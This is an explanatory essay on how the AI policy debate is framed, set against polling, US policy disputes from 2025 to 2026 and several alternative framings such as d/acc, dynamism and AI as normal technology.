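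These figures may understate support for accelerationism. AI companies are already moving very quickly, so someone who just wants the government to leave those companies alone could answer "about right". But even if we count everyone who gave that answer as an accelerationist, the camp includes only 35% of adults in AP-NORC's poll and 21% in Pew's.

People who think AI is moving too fast aren't necessarily safety advocates. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. About eight in ten adults in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said this about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation. At least three in ten must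 therefore give high priority to both human control and innovation, so their views don't fit the slogan "safety versus speed."

Many people also have mixed feelings. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The figures for June 2025 were almost the same, at 50%, 10% and 38%.

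The last big change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The share of people mainly concerned rose from 38% to 52%, while the share with mixed feelings fell from 46% to 36% and the share mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%. If the public had been splitting into two camps, excitement should have grown along with concern instead of falling.

People who use AI a lot do not necessarily want more of it. According to Gottfried and colleagues, adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans became less favourable towards AI in 2026, with the largest shift among young adults. These young people are speeding up the adoption of AI while distrusting it, so their behaviour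 and opinions would put them in different camps.

### Are there three camps, or more?

Writers who classify the people arguing about AI usually need at least three groups. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, divides them into boosters, realists and doomers. Boosters, such as Andreessen, mostly fear missing the benefits of AI. Realists, such as Gebru, worry about what powerful people will do to everyone else with AI. Doomers, such as Yudkowsky, worry that AI will end the world. The table gives each group's likely answer to three questions.

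| Question | Boosters | Realists | Doomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could something like AGI arrive within a few years? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should extinction be a major worry now? | No | No | Yes |
| Is too little regulation a bigger danger than too much? | No | Yes | Yes |

On each question, a different group disagrees with the other two. If the groups fell along a single scale from "safety" to "speed", the middle group would agree with at least one end on every yes-or-no question. So if the post describes the groups correctly, no such scale can represent them.

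Sorting people into two camps can mislead, because those on the same side may not agree about the risks or what to do next. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research threatens human existence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them, but for different reasons. LeCun thought that engineers could handle the dangers of a very beneficial technology, whereas Mitchell doubted that AI would soon be capable enough to threaten humanity and worried more about lost jobs and disinformation.

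*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier, 2023) divides people slightly differently, into those worried about the far future, those worried about present harms, and those motivated by business revenue or national security. The third group is a useful addition because companies and generals can want faster AI without having any theory about the future of intelligence.

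In the 2025 conference paper *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared a founding text from each of three groups. They used *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, for people worried about extinction, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for accelerationists, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR, for critics of present harms. They asked what future each text imagined, who would win and lose, how AI fitted into the history of technology, and how much control people had over its development.

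MIRI wants governments to halt AI development or control it strictly, with an "off switch" in case it becomes dangerous. Andreessen wants entrepreneurs to build without interference, and expects markets to spread the benefits. DAIR wants the people technology usually harms to help design it, and to be able to refuse it altogether. MIRI and DAIR both want to stop some AI systems, but MIRI would judge a system by whether it might escape control, while DAIR would consider whom it harms. DAIR could therefore object to a face-recognition program that helps the police arrest innocent people, even if the program met MIRI's standard.

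Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups treat the future of AI as predetermined. Their evidence doesn't support this very well, since MIRI calls for a halt and DAIR says that people can reshape or reject AI. They also use only one text for each group, so they can't show how much its members differ.

Those differences can be large. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the quarrel between "AI ethics", which focuses on present harms, and "AI alignment", which focuses on future loss of control. Both are supposed to be on the safety side, but members of the first group have accused the second of ignoring real victims, and the second has accused the first of ignoring the end of the world. The paper lists many questions that divide people within each group, including whether open models are dangerous, whether AI companies have too much power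 and whether anyone can resist the race to build stronger systems. Someone's answer to one of these is a clue to their other answers, but often a poor one. The paper also points out that the political left and right each contain people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't, and it says its general lessons also apply to the conflict between e/acc and more cautious views.

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* also describes a split within the American right. The "Tech Right", which includes Andreessen and Sacks, absorbed much of e/acc and wants fast development with little regulation. The "MAGA Base", which includes Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, distrusts large technology companies and worries about jobs, children and religious values. Justen works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, so he isn't a neutral observer of the safety movement,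 but The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a similar split, with several camps on the right, including one between the extremes. Saunders (2026), in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, argues that AI divides both parties internally, and that the Republicans' pro-AI coalition looks united but has three different fractures.

Opinions and alliances fall into at least three camps. The exact number depends on how detailed the classification is.

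### Who fits neither camp?

The leaders of the biggest AI laboratories are the most important exceptions to the two-camp division. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have all warned publicly about extinction, yet all build frontier models. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that Altman and Yudkowsky might agree about how dangerous AI is and disagree mainly about how hard it is to make safe. Someone who thinks the danger is great but manageable has a reason to spend heavily on alignment and still build quickly. Much of the industry follows this approach, which neither label describes.

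Yudkowsky has been on both sides. Justen quotes his 1998 declaration that reaching the Singularity as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life". He already believed that machines would far surpass people. He changed sides after he tried to work out how to make such a machine friendly and found no answer that satisfied him.

Many opponents of data centres don't belong to either camp. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, Silver (2026) reports that about 70% of Americans oppose building them in their own communities. In a poll reported by RealClearPolling, 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. These opponents could slow frontier AI considerably, since companies can't train models without data centres. But a homeowner worried about electricity bills would object just as much to a data centre used only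 for safety research.

### Who stood where on policy?

Policy disputes are a harder test than surveys because politicians and companies have to choose a side on a specific proposal. The table covers the main American disputes from 2025 to mid-2026. Its last column shows whether someone who knew only the two labels could have predicted who took which side.

| Issue | For fewer limits | For more limits | Do the labels predict this? |
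|---|---|---|---|
| Vance's Paris speech and the AI Action Plan, 2025 | The White House and the Tech Right | Safety advocates | Yes |
| Overriding state AI laws, 2025 | Sacks, Senator Ted Cruz, Governor Jared Polis | Safety advocates, Bannon, Senators Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul | Partly: they miss most of the politicians |
| California and New York laws on frontier AI | Most accelerationists | Anthropic and other safety advocates | Mostly |
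| Selling advanced chips to China | The Tech Right | Safety advocates and national security hawks | Partly: they miss the hawks |
| Open-weight models, July 2026 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI | Anthropic, which opposed a ban but wanted a crackdown on copying | Partly: both sides appealed to safety |
| Government testing before release, May–June 2026 | Critics of secret or unlawful reviews | The White House | No |
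| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Anthropic | The Commerce Department | No: the labels predict the reverse |

The labels work best when the question is whether governments should regulate AI at all. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech at the Paris AI Action Summit. The White House's AI Action Plan continued this theme in July, with a section on removing "red tape and onerous regulation" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

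Governments retreated from some meanings of safety much more than from others. The British institute stopped working on bias, and the American plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guidance on AI risk. Both the British and American institutes kept testing models for dangerous abilities. A year later, the British one produced some of the evidence that led the White House to change its position.

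The laws in California and New York also divided people roughly as expected. Anthropic supported them, and accelerationists complained. But Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed California's law in 2025, had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, so he fits neither camp well. Musk, who was already running xAI, had publicly supported that stricter bill.

### The alliance against pre-emption

In the summer of 2025 Sacks and his allies tried to get Congress to pass a moratorium that would penalise states for regulating AI. Justen recounts how Bannon, Hawley, Paul and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed it alongside Sanders and Warren. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

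That vote exaggerates the agreement, because Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Still, the opponents could defeat it only because they came from both parties. They won again in November, when supporters tried to add similar language to a defence bill and more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against it. In December, Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" rules. Bannon called the order unenforceable.

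The opponents had very different reasons. Qureshi summarises an account in which the wider anti-AI coalition includes unions that fear job losses, environmentalists who oppose data centres, social conservatives who dislike AI companions, and people who think Washington shouldn't override the states. Most of these people could support a state law protecting children from chatbots without caring about superintelligence. Polis, a Democrat, signed one of the first major state AI laws as governor of Colorado in 2024, but a year later he supported a federal moratorium.

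An alliance like this can block a law more easily than it can write one. Its members could defeat pre-emption by agreeing only that states should be free to act, but to pass a national law they would have to decide whether its main purpose was to protect jobs, children or human control of AI. Safety advocates therefore can't assume that everyone who voted with them in July 2025 wants to slow frontier AI development.

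### China, chips and open models

Nearly everyone in Washington says they want to beat China, so this stated goal is a poor guide to which policies they will support. Justen reports that safety advocates and traditional national security hawks want strict limits on chip exports to keep China behind. The Tech Right wants to sell more chips to make other countries depend on American technology. Both sides say their policy would help America win.

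The label "accelerationist" implies opposition to export controls only if accelerationists want everyone's AI to improve faster. If they mainly want America to win, they might well support the controls, as many hawks do. Safety advocates could support them because fewer chips in China could give American companies time to be careful, or oppose them because the controls could make China less willing to sign the treaty that a global slowdown would need. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for wanting to deny China advanced chips while its leaders support an international effort to control the pace of AI.

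In July 2026 the debate turned to open-weight models. Chinese companies were releasing strong ones, and American companies feared that the government might restrict all such models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 24 July, signed by 235 companies and organisations, that defended open-weight models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Google also signed, according to the Internet Governance Project.

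Anthropic didn't sign, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among its investors. Three days later it said that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It did want a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation*, in which a company trains its model on answers from someone else's model. The letter's signatories defended distillation as a normal and useful technique.

The signatories also argued for open models on safety grounds. They said that outsiders can inspect open models, and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. Anthropic answered that criminals could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both arguments are reasonable, and they apply to different dangers. Publishing a model's weights helps researchers find its flaws, but nobody can take the model back if it proves dangerous.

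Commercial interest explains the sides at least as well as ideology does. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when more companies have models to run. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, loses when free competitors train on those models' answers. But OpenAI has the same problem and signed the letter, so commercial interest isn't the whole explanation.

### Mythos and the White House

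The two labels failed most clearly in spring 2026, when the Trump administration began to consider testing AI models before release. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) traces the change to Anthropic's Mythos, which is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The British AI Security Institute found that an attacker with little skill could use either model to carry out extensive cyberattacks. Both companies withheld their models from the general public.

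In May, Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said that AI might need a process like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses to approve medicines. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. In it, he praised American innovation and said the order did not create any compulsory licence.

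Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed compulsory export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

A government known for favoring acceleration had thus restricted the products of the company best known for safety. That decision is hard to predict from the labels, but it makes more sense as one about national security. The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic in February for limiting what the Pentagon could do with Claude. In both cases, officials wanted more power over who could use the technology and for what.

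The Internet Governance Project reports several objections to the June order. Companies could hardly refuse a "voluntary" review by a government that had punished Anthropic for disobedience. The benchmarks were to be secret, and a company that failed would have no appeal. Accelerationists who fear government power should agree with these objections, and so should safety advocates, because nobody outside the government can tell whether secret tests measure danger or political loyalty.

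The Trump administration wanted to inspect the most dangerous models before release, but it also wanted development of stronger ones to continue. Ortutay and Sanders report that by the autumn, when leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown, Trump was resisting it because he feared that China would gain an advantage. The administration's two aims are compatible, because testing a finished model mainly delays its release, and a company can train the next one in the meantime. They seem incoherent to those who treat safety and speed as one scale, as the Internet Governance Project does.

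### Was the choice always false, or are people making it real?

Frazier argues that the split between accelerationists and doomers "was always a false choice". A person can want Americans to have the best AI as soon as possible and still want hospitals and water systems to repair their software before attackers get a tool like Mythos. Frazier expects the public backlash against AI to grow if people think officials are knowingly bypassing safeguards. He supports testing before release, provided Congress authorises it and reviews the rules regularly.

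Frazier is right about cyberattacks, where a few weeks of preparation can prevent a great deal of harm while delaying the benefits only slightly. His argument is harder to extend to superintelligence. If Yudkowsky is right, the danger begins when a company trains the system, so a test just before release comes too late. Frazier has found a good compromise between caution and the spread of existing models, but he hasn't resolved the dispute about whether to build much stronger ones.

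He dates the collapse of the binary to May 2026, which also seems late. The alliance against pre-emption had brought together members of both supposed camps ten months earlier.

Other writers worry that people are making the inaccurate two-camp description come true. Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) warns that AI policy is "negatively polarizing" into accelerationists and "safetyists", meaning that people choose a position mainly because they dislike those who hold the opposite one. The article calls this a mistake that makes compromise impossible. It complains that safetyists obsess over the other side's election spending, while accelerationists fret about California's law, which it describes as not very harmful and in many ways good. It says both sides overlook the defenders of the status quo, who usually have more influence on politics.

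Political scientists call it *sorting* when people bring their opinions into line with their side's. Consider three yes-or-no questions: whether to test models before release, whether to restrict chip exports, and whether to let states regulate AI. If opinion on each question is evenly divided and the answers are unrelated, only a quarter of people will give three "safety" answers or three "acceleration" answers, because those are two of eight equally likely combinations. If everyone copies their own side, all of them will. Opinion would then fall into two camps without anyone having learned anything new about testing, chip exports or state regulation.

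Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting makes destructive conflict more likely, because each side finds it easier to stereotype the other. They recommend that people become "surprising validators", who say openly when they agree with their opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's praise for California's law is an example, since the foundation generally favours faster technological progress.

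Some evidence suggests that politicians and activists are sorting into two camps. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", a phrase everyone supports but each side defines differently. Kraus reports that some Republicans have come to hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Cruz accused a nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that resembled censorship. A senator who hears "safety" that way may oppose a test for biological weapons that he would otherwise support. The word matters less if officials can avoid it. The White House, for example, presented its own tests as a matter of security.

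Campaign spending can also unite people. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht argues that the accelerationists' early election strategy made supporters of regulation band together and helped create a populist alliance against the accelerationists. If so, the strategy brought together opponents who otherwise had little in common.

Voters are less divided by party. YouGov's poll at the end of May 2026 found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. The gap was five percentage points in the first poll and 22 in the second, but the pollsters used different questions and samples, so this is only weak evidence that the parties are moving apart. AP-NORC also found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Since most Republicans still think AI is developing too fast, a Republican politician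 who adopts the accelerationist label takes a position that most of the party's voters reject.

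## What other framings have been proposed?

Writers who think "safety versus speed" misdescribes AI policy have proposed at least seven other framings. Most of these framings start from a different question, such as which technologies to develop first or who should decide. A new framing is useful if it leads to policies that someone thinking only about speed would overlook, and several of these do. In hard cases, though, the old disagreements about danger and trust tend to recur.

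### Which technologies should come first?

Bostrom proposed *differential technological development* in 2002. He wanted people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace.

Suppose biologists will learn to design a deadly virus in five years, but factories able to produce a vaccine in time will take eight. People will be defenceless for three years. If all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to 18 months, and if it all goes half as fast, the gap grows to six years. If extra money brings the factories forward to year four, there is no gap. In this example, slowing everything down is the worst option unless people use the extra time to make sure the factories come first.

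In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues refined the idea by distinguishing three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology makes a dangerous one less harmful, a defensive technology limits the damage, and a substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. For climate change, examples might be carbon capture at a power station, a sea wall and a wind farm, respectively.

A research funder who accepted this principle could pay for air filters and faster vaccines now and postpone grants for experiments that make viruses more contagious. Someone who wanted to speed up or slow down all of biology would have no reason to treat those projects differently.

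The main difficulty is that people often can't tell in advance which technologies will protect them. RLHF began as alignment research and helped create ChatGPT, which intensified the race. Funders can reply that every grant already relies on a guess about where the research will lead. They can also say that some cases are easy, since cleaner indoor air is of little use to an attacker. The reply is much weaker for general-purpose AI, because a stronger model may speed up work on both vaccines and biological weapons.

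### Defence without a central authority

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added the condition that protective technology shouldn't require people to hand more power to a central authority. He called the result *d/acc*. Buterin (2025) spells the name out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" and explains it by removing one part at a time.

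Without the emphasis on defence, d/acc becomes a decentralised version of e/acc. If attacking is easier than defending, people live in constant danger until somebody offers to protect them and takes charge permanently. Without decentralisation, a government might keep people safe by watching everyone, but it may itself be the danger. Buterin points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever secretly keeps developing it gets ahead.

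He illustrates the alternative with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Scientists sequence the virus, buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket devices that can detect the virus after a software update. People put on masks if their devices beep, and the outbreak ends within two months, although most people have hardly changed their behaviour.

One of Buterin's proposals would make the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Banks, laboratories and data centres would then have a strong reason to improve their security, whoever built the AI. The rule would also punish victims of hacking, including small organisations that can't afford good security, so it would probably need insurance or public money to be fair.

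Some technologies favour attack so strongly that defensive research barely helps. Eighty years after the first nuclear weapons, nobody can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, and governments rely partly on keeping bomb materials scarce. Buterin accepts that non-proliferation has worked so far, but he doesn't expect such restrictions to last forever.

Buterin takes another objection from safety advocates more seriously. They argue that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people won't have time to build all these defences and must also slow down the dangerous technology. His first answer is liability. If that isn't enough, he would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if it received new signatures each week from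 three international bodies. The signatures would work for every machine or none, so a government couldn't exempt its army.

The soft pause is an emergency measure within an idea that has "acceleration" in its name, but it would be harsher than the 2023 pause letter, the most famous proposal to slow AI down. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, a 90% cut in compute would slow research to about 32% of its normal pace, so researchers would make just under four months' worth of progress in a year. The same chips also serve customers, so the cut would shut down most existing AI services, which the letter would have left running.

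It also brings back the problem of central authority. Because the hardware would need all three signatures, any one of the bodies could stop the world's largest AI systems by refusing to sign. If each had a 2% chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be about 6%. A switch that affects everyone equally is harder to abuse than a power to choose winners, but people would still have to trust whoever controls it.

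### Dynamism against stasis

In 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, borrowed a different distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts *dynamism*, a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with *stasis*, a world that authorities design and regulate to keep it stable. People on the left and the right can favour either.

Toner thinks much work on AI safety leans towards stasis. Some safety advocates want only a few companies to build powerful AI, with close surveillance of everybody else. This might prevent extinction but leave ordinary people with little freedom to try new things. Toner wants safety advocates to look for ways to reduce risk that preserve this freedom. People overlook that possibility if they assume safety requires control.

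When a frontier model first gains a dangerous ability, some months usually pass before cheap or open models have it too. Toner calls this period an *adaptation buffer* and would use it to prepare society instead of trying to stop the ability from ever spreading. If a new model could help someone make a virus, for instance, governments could use the buffer to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers' orders.

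David Manheim, a policy researcher, objects that dynamism depends on stability. Postrel wants people to make lasting agreements that courts will enforce, which is hard if AI keeps changing what the agreements are worth. Manheim also distinguishes building things, such as homes and power lines, from developing technologies that could transform society. He thinks people shouldn't need collective permission to build a bridge, but that developing smarter-than-human AI requires a collective decision.

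Faster house-building and slower superintelligence research could both be right, just as a city may want more buses and less pollution, so he doesn't want a compromise in which everything moves at medium speed. Toner accepts that some safety work is compatible with dynamism, and Manheim doubts that they really disagree.

If Manheim is right, a dynamist could support a pause on superintelligence to protect people's freedom to experiment with less dangerous things. An accelerationist would answer that superintelligence is the most valuable experiment. Dynamism is a good reason to distrust permanent controls, but it can't show whether superintelligence should be an exception.

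### Progress, safety and participation

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how groups make decisions about technology, adds participation as a third value alongside safety and progress. Its "Transformative Technology Trilemma" describes three ways societies can fail to combine them. "Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety, "authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation, and "shared stagnation" gives up progress.

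The two-camp picture groups together safety advocates who may disagree on the third value. One might want a panel of experts to control AI, while another wants voters to. The Project favours policies that give the public a direct role. In 2023 it worked with Anthropic to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, and Anthropic trained a model on the results.

Shortly before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, Bengio and the researcher Daniel Privitera argued in TIME that "we do not have to choose" between the three values. They warned of *false polarisation*, in which people overestimate how much others disagree with them, adopt a harsher tone, and so create a real division. Among other things, they proposed making the developers of general-purpose models responsible for safety, so that a three-person start-up building on such a model wouldn't have to repeat the safety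 work.

The values still conflict in their other proposals. They suggested allowing only certified laboratories to train the next generation of models, which would keep most people from helping to build them. They also thought governments might need to pause some AI development, which would delay progress.

Bengio and Privitera separate access from oversight. Citizens can vote on nuclear policy without owning plutonium, and they could also help supervise AI laboratories without having copies of the models. This resolves part of the conflict, but a society that values progress, safety and democracy would still have to choose among them if a majority wanted to go faster than safety inspectors advised.

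### What if AI is a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who criticised the pause letter, reject an assumption that both camps tend to share. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies and don't expect a sudden superintelligence that escapes human control. Electricity was "normal" in this sense and still changed nearly everything, but factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need time to adapt to AI as well.

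They therefore recommend *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, over *non-proliferation*, which tries to keep most people from getting powerful AI. The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of resilience policy: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and political skills that defence requires, taking steps that would help however AI develops, and taking steps that make sense only if people stay in control. For example, governments could fund hospitals to replace old software and keep backups, which would help against both human and AI attackers.

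In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call non-proliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. Suppose, for example, that limits on access to a model let through 5% of attacks. Four separate defences that each stop 60% of attacks would let through 2.6%, provided they don't all fail for the same reasons. But if institutions build only two of the four, 16% get through.

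The main practical objection to resilience is that it requires so many people to act. A government can restrict a handful of AI companies far more easily than it can improve security in every hospital, school and water system. Stephen Downes, who blogs about technology and education, thinks this is a real problem, but not the only one. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American federal government has been slow to invest in resilience. They warn that officials may otherwise have to take drastic measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

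Their account of "extraordinary" measures also explains why they resist them. As Downes reports, such measures tend to restrict people because of expected rather than demonstrated harm, limit people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass normal government. These are good reasons for caution about emergency powers, but they are less persuasive when the risk is extinction, because nobody could regulate after that harm had been demonstrated.

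Narayanan and Kapoor describe their prediction as "the median outcome". The median outcome is a sensible basis for most planning, but people also prepare for unlikely disasters, as they do when they buy fire insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that drastic restrictions do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Both arguments depend on how likely dangerous superintelligence is. If a restriction does one unit of harm in a normal world and prevents 20 units in a world with dangerous superintelligence, it is worthwhile when the chance of the dangerous world is above about 5%. Someone who thinks sudden superintelligence is nearly impossible will therefore choose resilience, while someone who puts the chance at 20% will also want restrictions. Recent evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic should make people less confident that progress inside laboratories will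 be gradual, but it has much less bearing on how quickly hospitals and factories will change.

### Can innovation make AI safe?

The philosopher James Brusseau argues that ethics should help people innovate instead of restraining them. In December 2022 he set out an "acceleration AI ethics" based on a contrast between two image generators from that year. OpenAI at first admitted people to DALL-E 2 only from a waiting list and filtered what they could make, while Stability AI published Stable Diffusion for anyone to download.

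Brusseau draws five principles from the more open strategy. Uncertainty should encourage people to explore, innovation is valuable in itself, and the remedy for problems with AI is usually more AI. Rules should come from many users and developers rather than one authority, and ethicists should work inside development teams instead of judging from outside.

The two-camp picture usually treats safety as something that reduces innovation, so an ethicist whose job is to help a team release its product doesn't fit easily into it. A company following Brusseau might put such an ethicist on every project, where they could catch problems that an outside committee would notice only after the release. It might also respond to a wave of fake images with a better detector.

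The approach works best when people can correct mistakes. People soon used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic fakes, and Stability AI couldn't recall the copies of the model they had downloaded. A detector may show viewers that a picture is fake, but it doesn't undo the harm to the person in it. An accelerationist could reply that restrictions also cause permanent harm, for example when they delay a new drug and a patient dies before it arrives.

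That reply repeats the argument about delay from the case for speed. Valuing innovation for its own sake can't settle that argument, because a safety advocate can do so and still value survival more. "More AI" also makes people safer only if the additional systems do what their makers intend, which safety advocates doubt.

### Who holds power over AI?

A last group of writers thinks the important division is between people who make decisions about AI and people who have to live with those decisions. *We are fighting a shared battle* says the root cause of AI's harms, whether or not they include extinction, is companies' power to make unilateral decisions. Schneier later wrote that all three factions he saw in the AI debate want power.

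The AI Now Institute is a research group critical of large technology companies. Its report *Artificial Power* urges people to contest the industry's plans whether or not its products work well. This position differs from those of both the safety and acceleration camps. A perfectly reliable system for monitoring warehouse workers would satisfy an engineer who cares about product safety and an accelerationist who wants adoption, but the workers might still want the right to refuse it. People who share the report's view might support a law that gives employees a vote before their employer installs such a system, or one that stops cloud companies from owning large stakes in AI laboratories.

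In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez wrote in June 2026 that the AI community was splitting between people who would leave a few companies in control and people who would release powerful open models without adequate supervision. They think both options are bad, and propose independent institutions that would do frontier research in the public interest, train experts and advise governments. These institutions wouldn't always publish model weights or trade secrets, but they might give trusted researchers secure access under rules that companies couldn't change at will.

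Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that some frontier laboratories began with much the same aim, then took investors' money because research became expensive. They propose permanent support from governments, companies and charities. That might work for a modest institute, but staying at the frontier would mean competing with laboratories that spend billions of dollars a year on research compute. The institution would also be less independent of companies if they provided much of its money.

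Spreading power can increase other dangers. Suppose each laboratory able to build superintelligence has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. With two laboratories, the total risk is about 10%, and with ten it is about 40%. A supporter of spreading power could reply that a company facing strong public opposition would take fewer risks, so the 5% would fall. This is plausible, but the risk per laboratory would have to fall to about 1% for ten laboratories to be as safe as two at 5%.

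Framing the debate around power does not settle whether to trust regulators or laboratories, because people who agree that power matters disagree about whom to fear. A critic of large companies may want the government to control frontier AI. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety law. Andreessen fears companies and officials working together.

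### What should a company do with a model that finds software flaws?

Suppose a company has trained a model that can find security flaws in a program's code and write working attacks, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The program's maintainers could use the model to fix the flaws, and criminals could use it to break in. Few of the writers above have discussed exactly this case, so the table applies their principles to it.

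| Framing | What should happen to the model? | Which old disagreement comes back? |
|---|---|---|
| Differential development | Maintainers of important software get it before anyone else | Can they finish the repairs before attackers get a similar model? |
| d/acc | Defenders get it quickly, without one company deciding for long who they are | Do open tools help defenders more than attackers? |
| Dynamism | The company restricts it for a limited time, while others prepare | What if they aren't ready when the time runs out? |
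| Progress, safety and participation | A publicly accountable body supervises early access | Can such a body decide quickly and keep secrets? |
| Normal technology | Governments fund repairs and backups everywhere, and don't rely on restricting the model | Will enough institutions act in time? |
| Acceleration AI ethics | The company shares it widely and builds defensive tools from it | Could people recover from an early disaster? |
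| Power | The company loses its sole right to decide | Should people trust officials more than companies? |

The sharpest disagreement is over wide release, which Brusseau's principles favour and differential development would postpone. Buterin's principles give reasons both for and against delay, because a head start for defenders improves security but also lets one company decide which banks and governments to protect. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, liked resilience but thought that temporary non-proliferation might already be necessary. The reader cited Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software.

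### Can defence keep up with attack?

Several of these recommendations depend on whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cyber conflict. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concluded that AI could change the balance in ways that are "both significant and difficult to measure".

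A program contains a limited number of flaws, and its owner can search for them before attackers do. This weakens the usual argument that attackers have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and each search finds 90% of those that remain. After three searches and repairs, an average of 0.1 flaws is left, so an attacker with the same tool will usually find nothing. This result depends on every flaw being equally easy to find. If the defender's model always misses a certain kind of mistake, repeating the search won't help, and an attacker with a better model may find it at once.

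In *Vitalik*, a translated essay on software security, Buterin (2026) expects AI to favour defenders after a difficult transition. He puts much of his hope in *formal verification*, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has some stated property. This has been possible for decades, but writing the proofs was so laborious that few programmers bothered. AI can now write both the program and the proof. Buterin imagines a small, thoroughly verified core that protects a person's money and data, surrounded by less reliable programs with very limited permissions.

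Proofs can fail to protect people if programmers prove the wrong property or verify only part of a system. Buterin describes a partly verified cryptography library that in 2025 produced different keys and signatures on different machines from the same input. The mistake was in a part whose proof was unfinished. Even a perfect program can leak a secret through the electrical signals of the computer running it.

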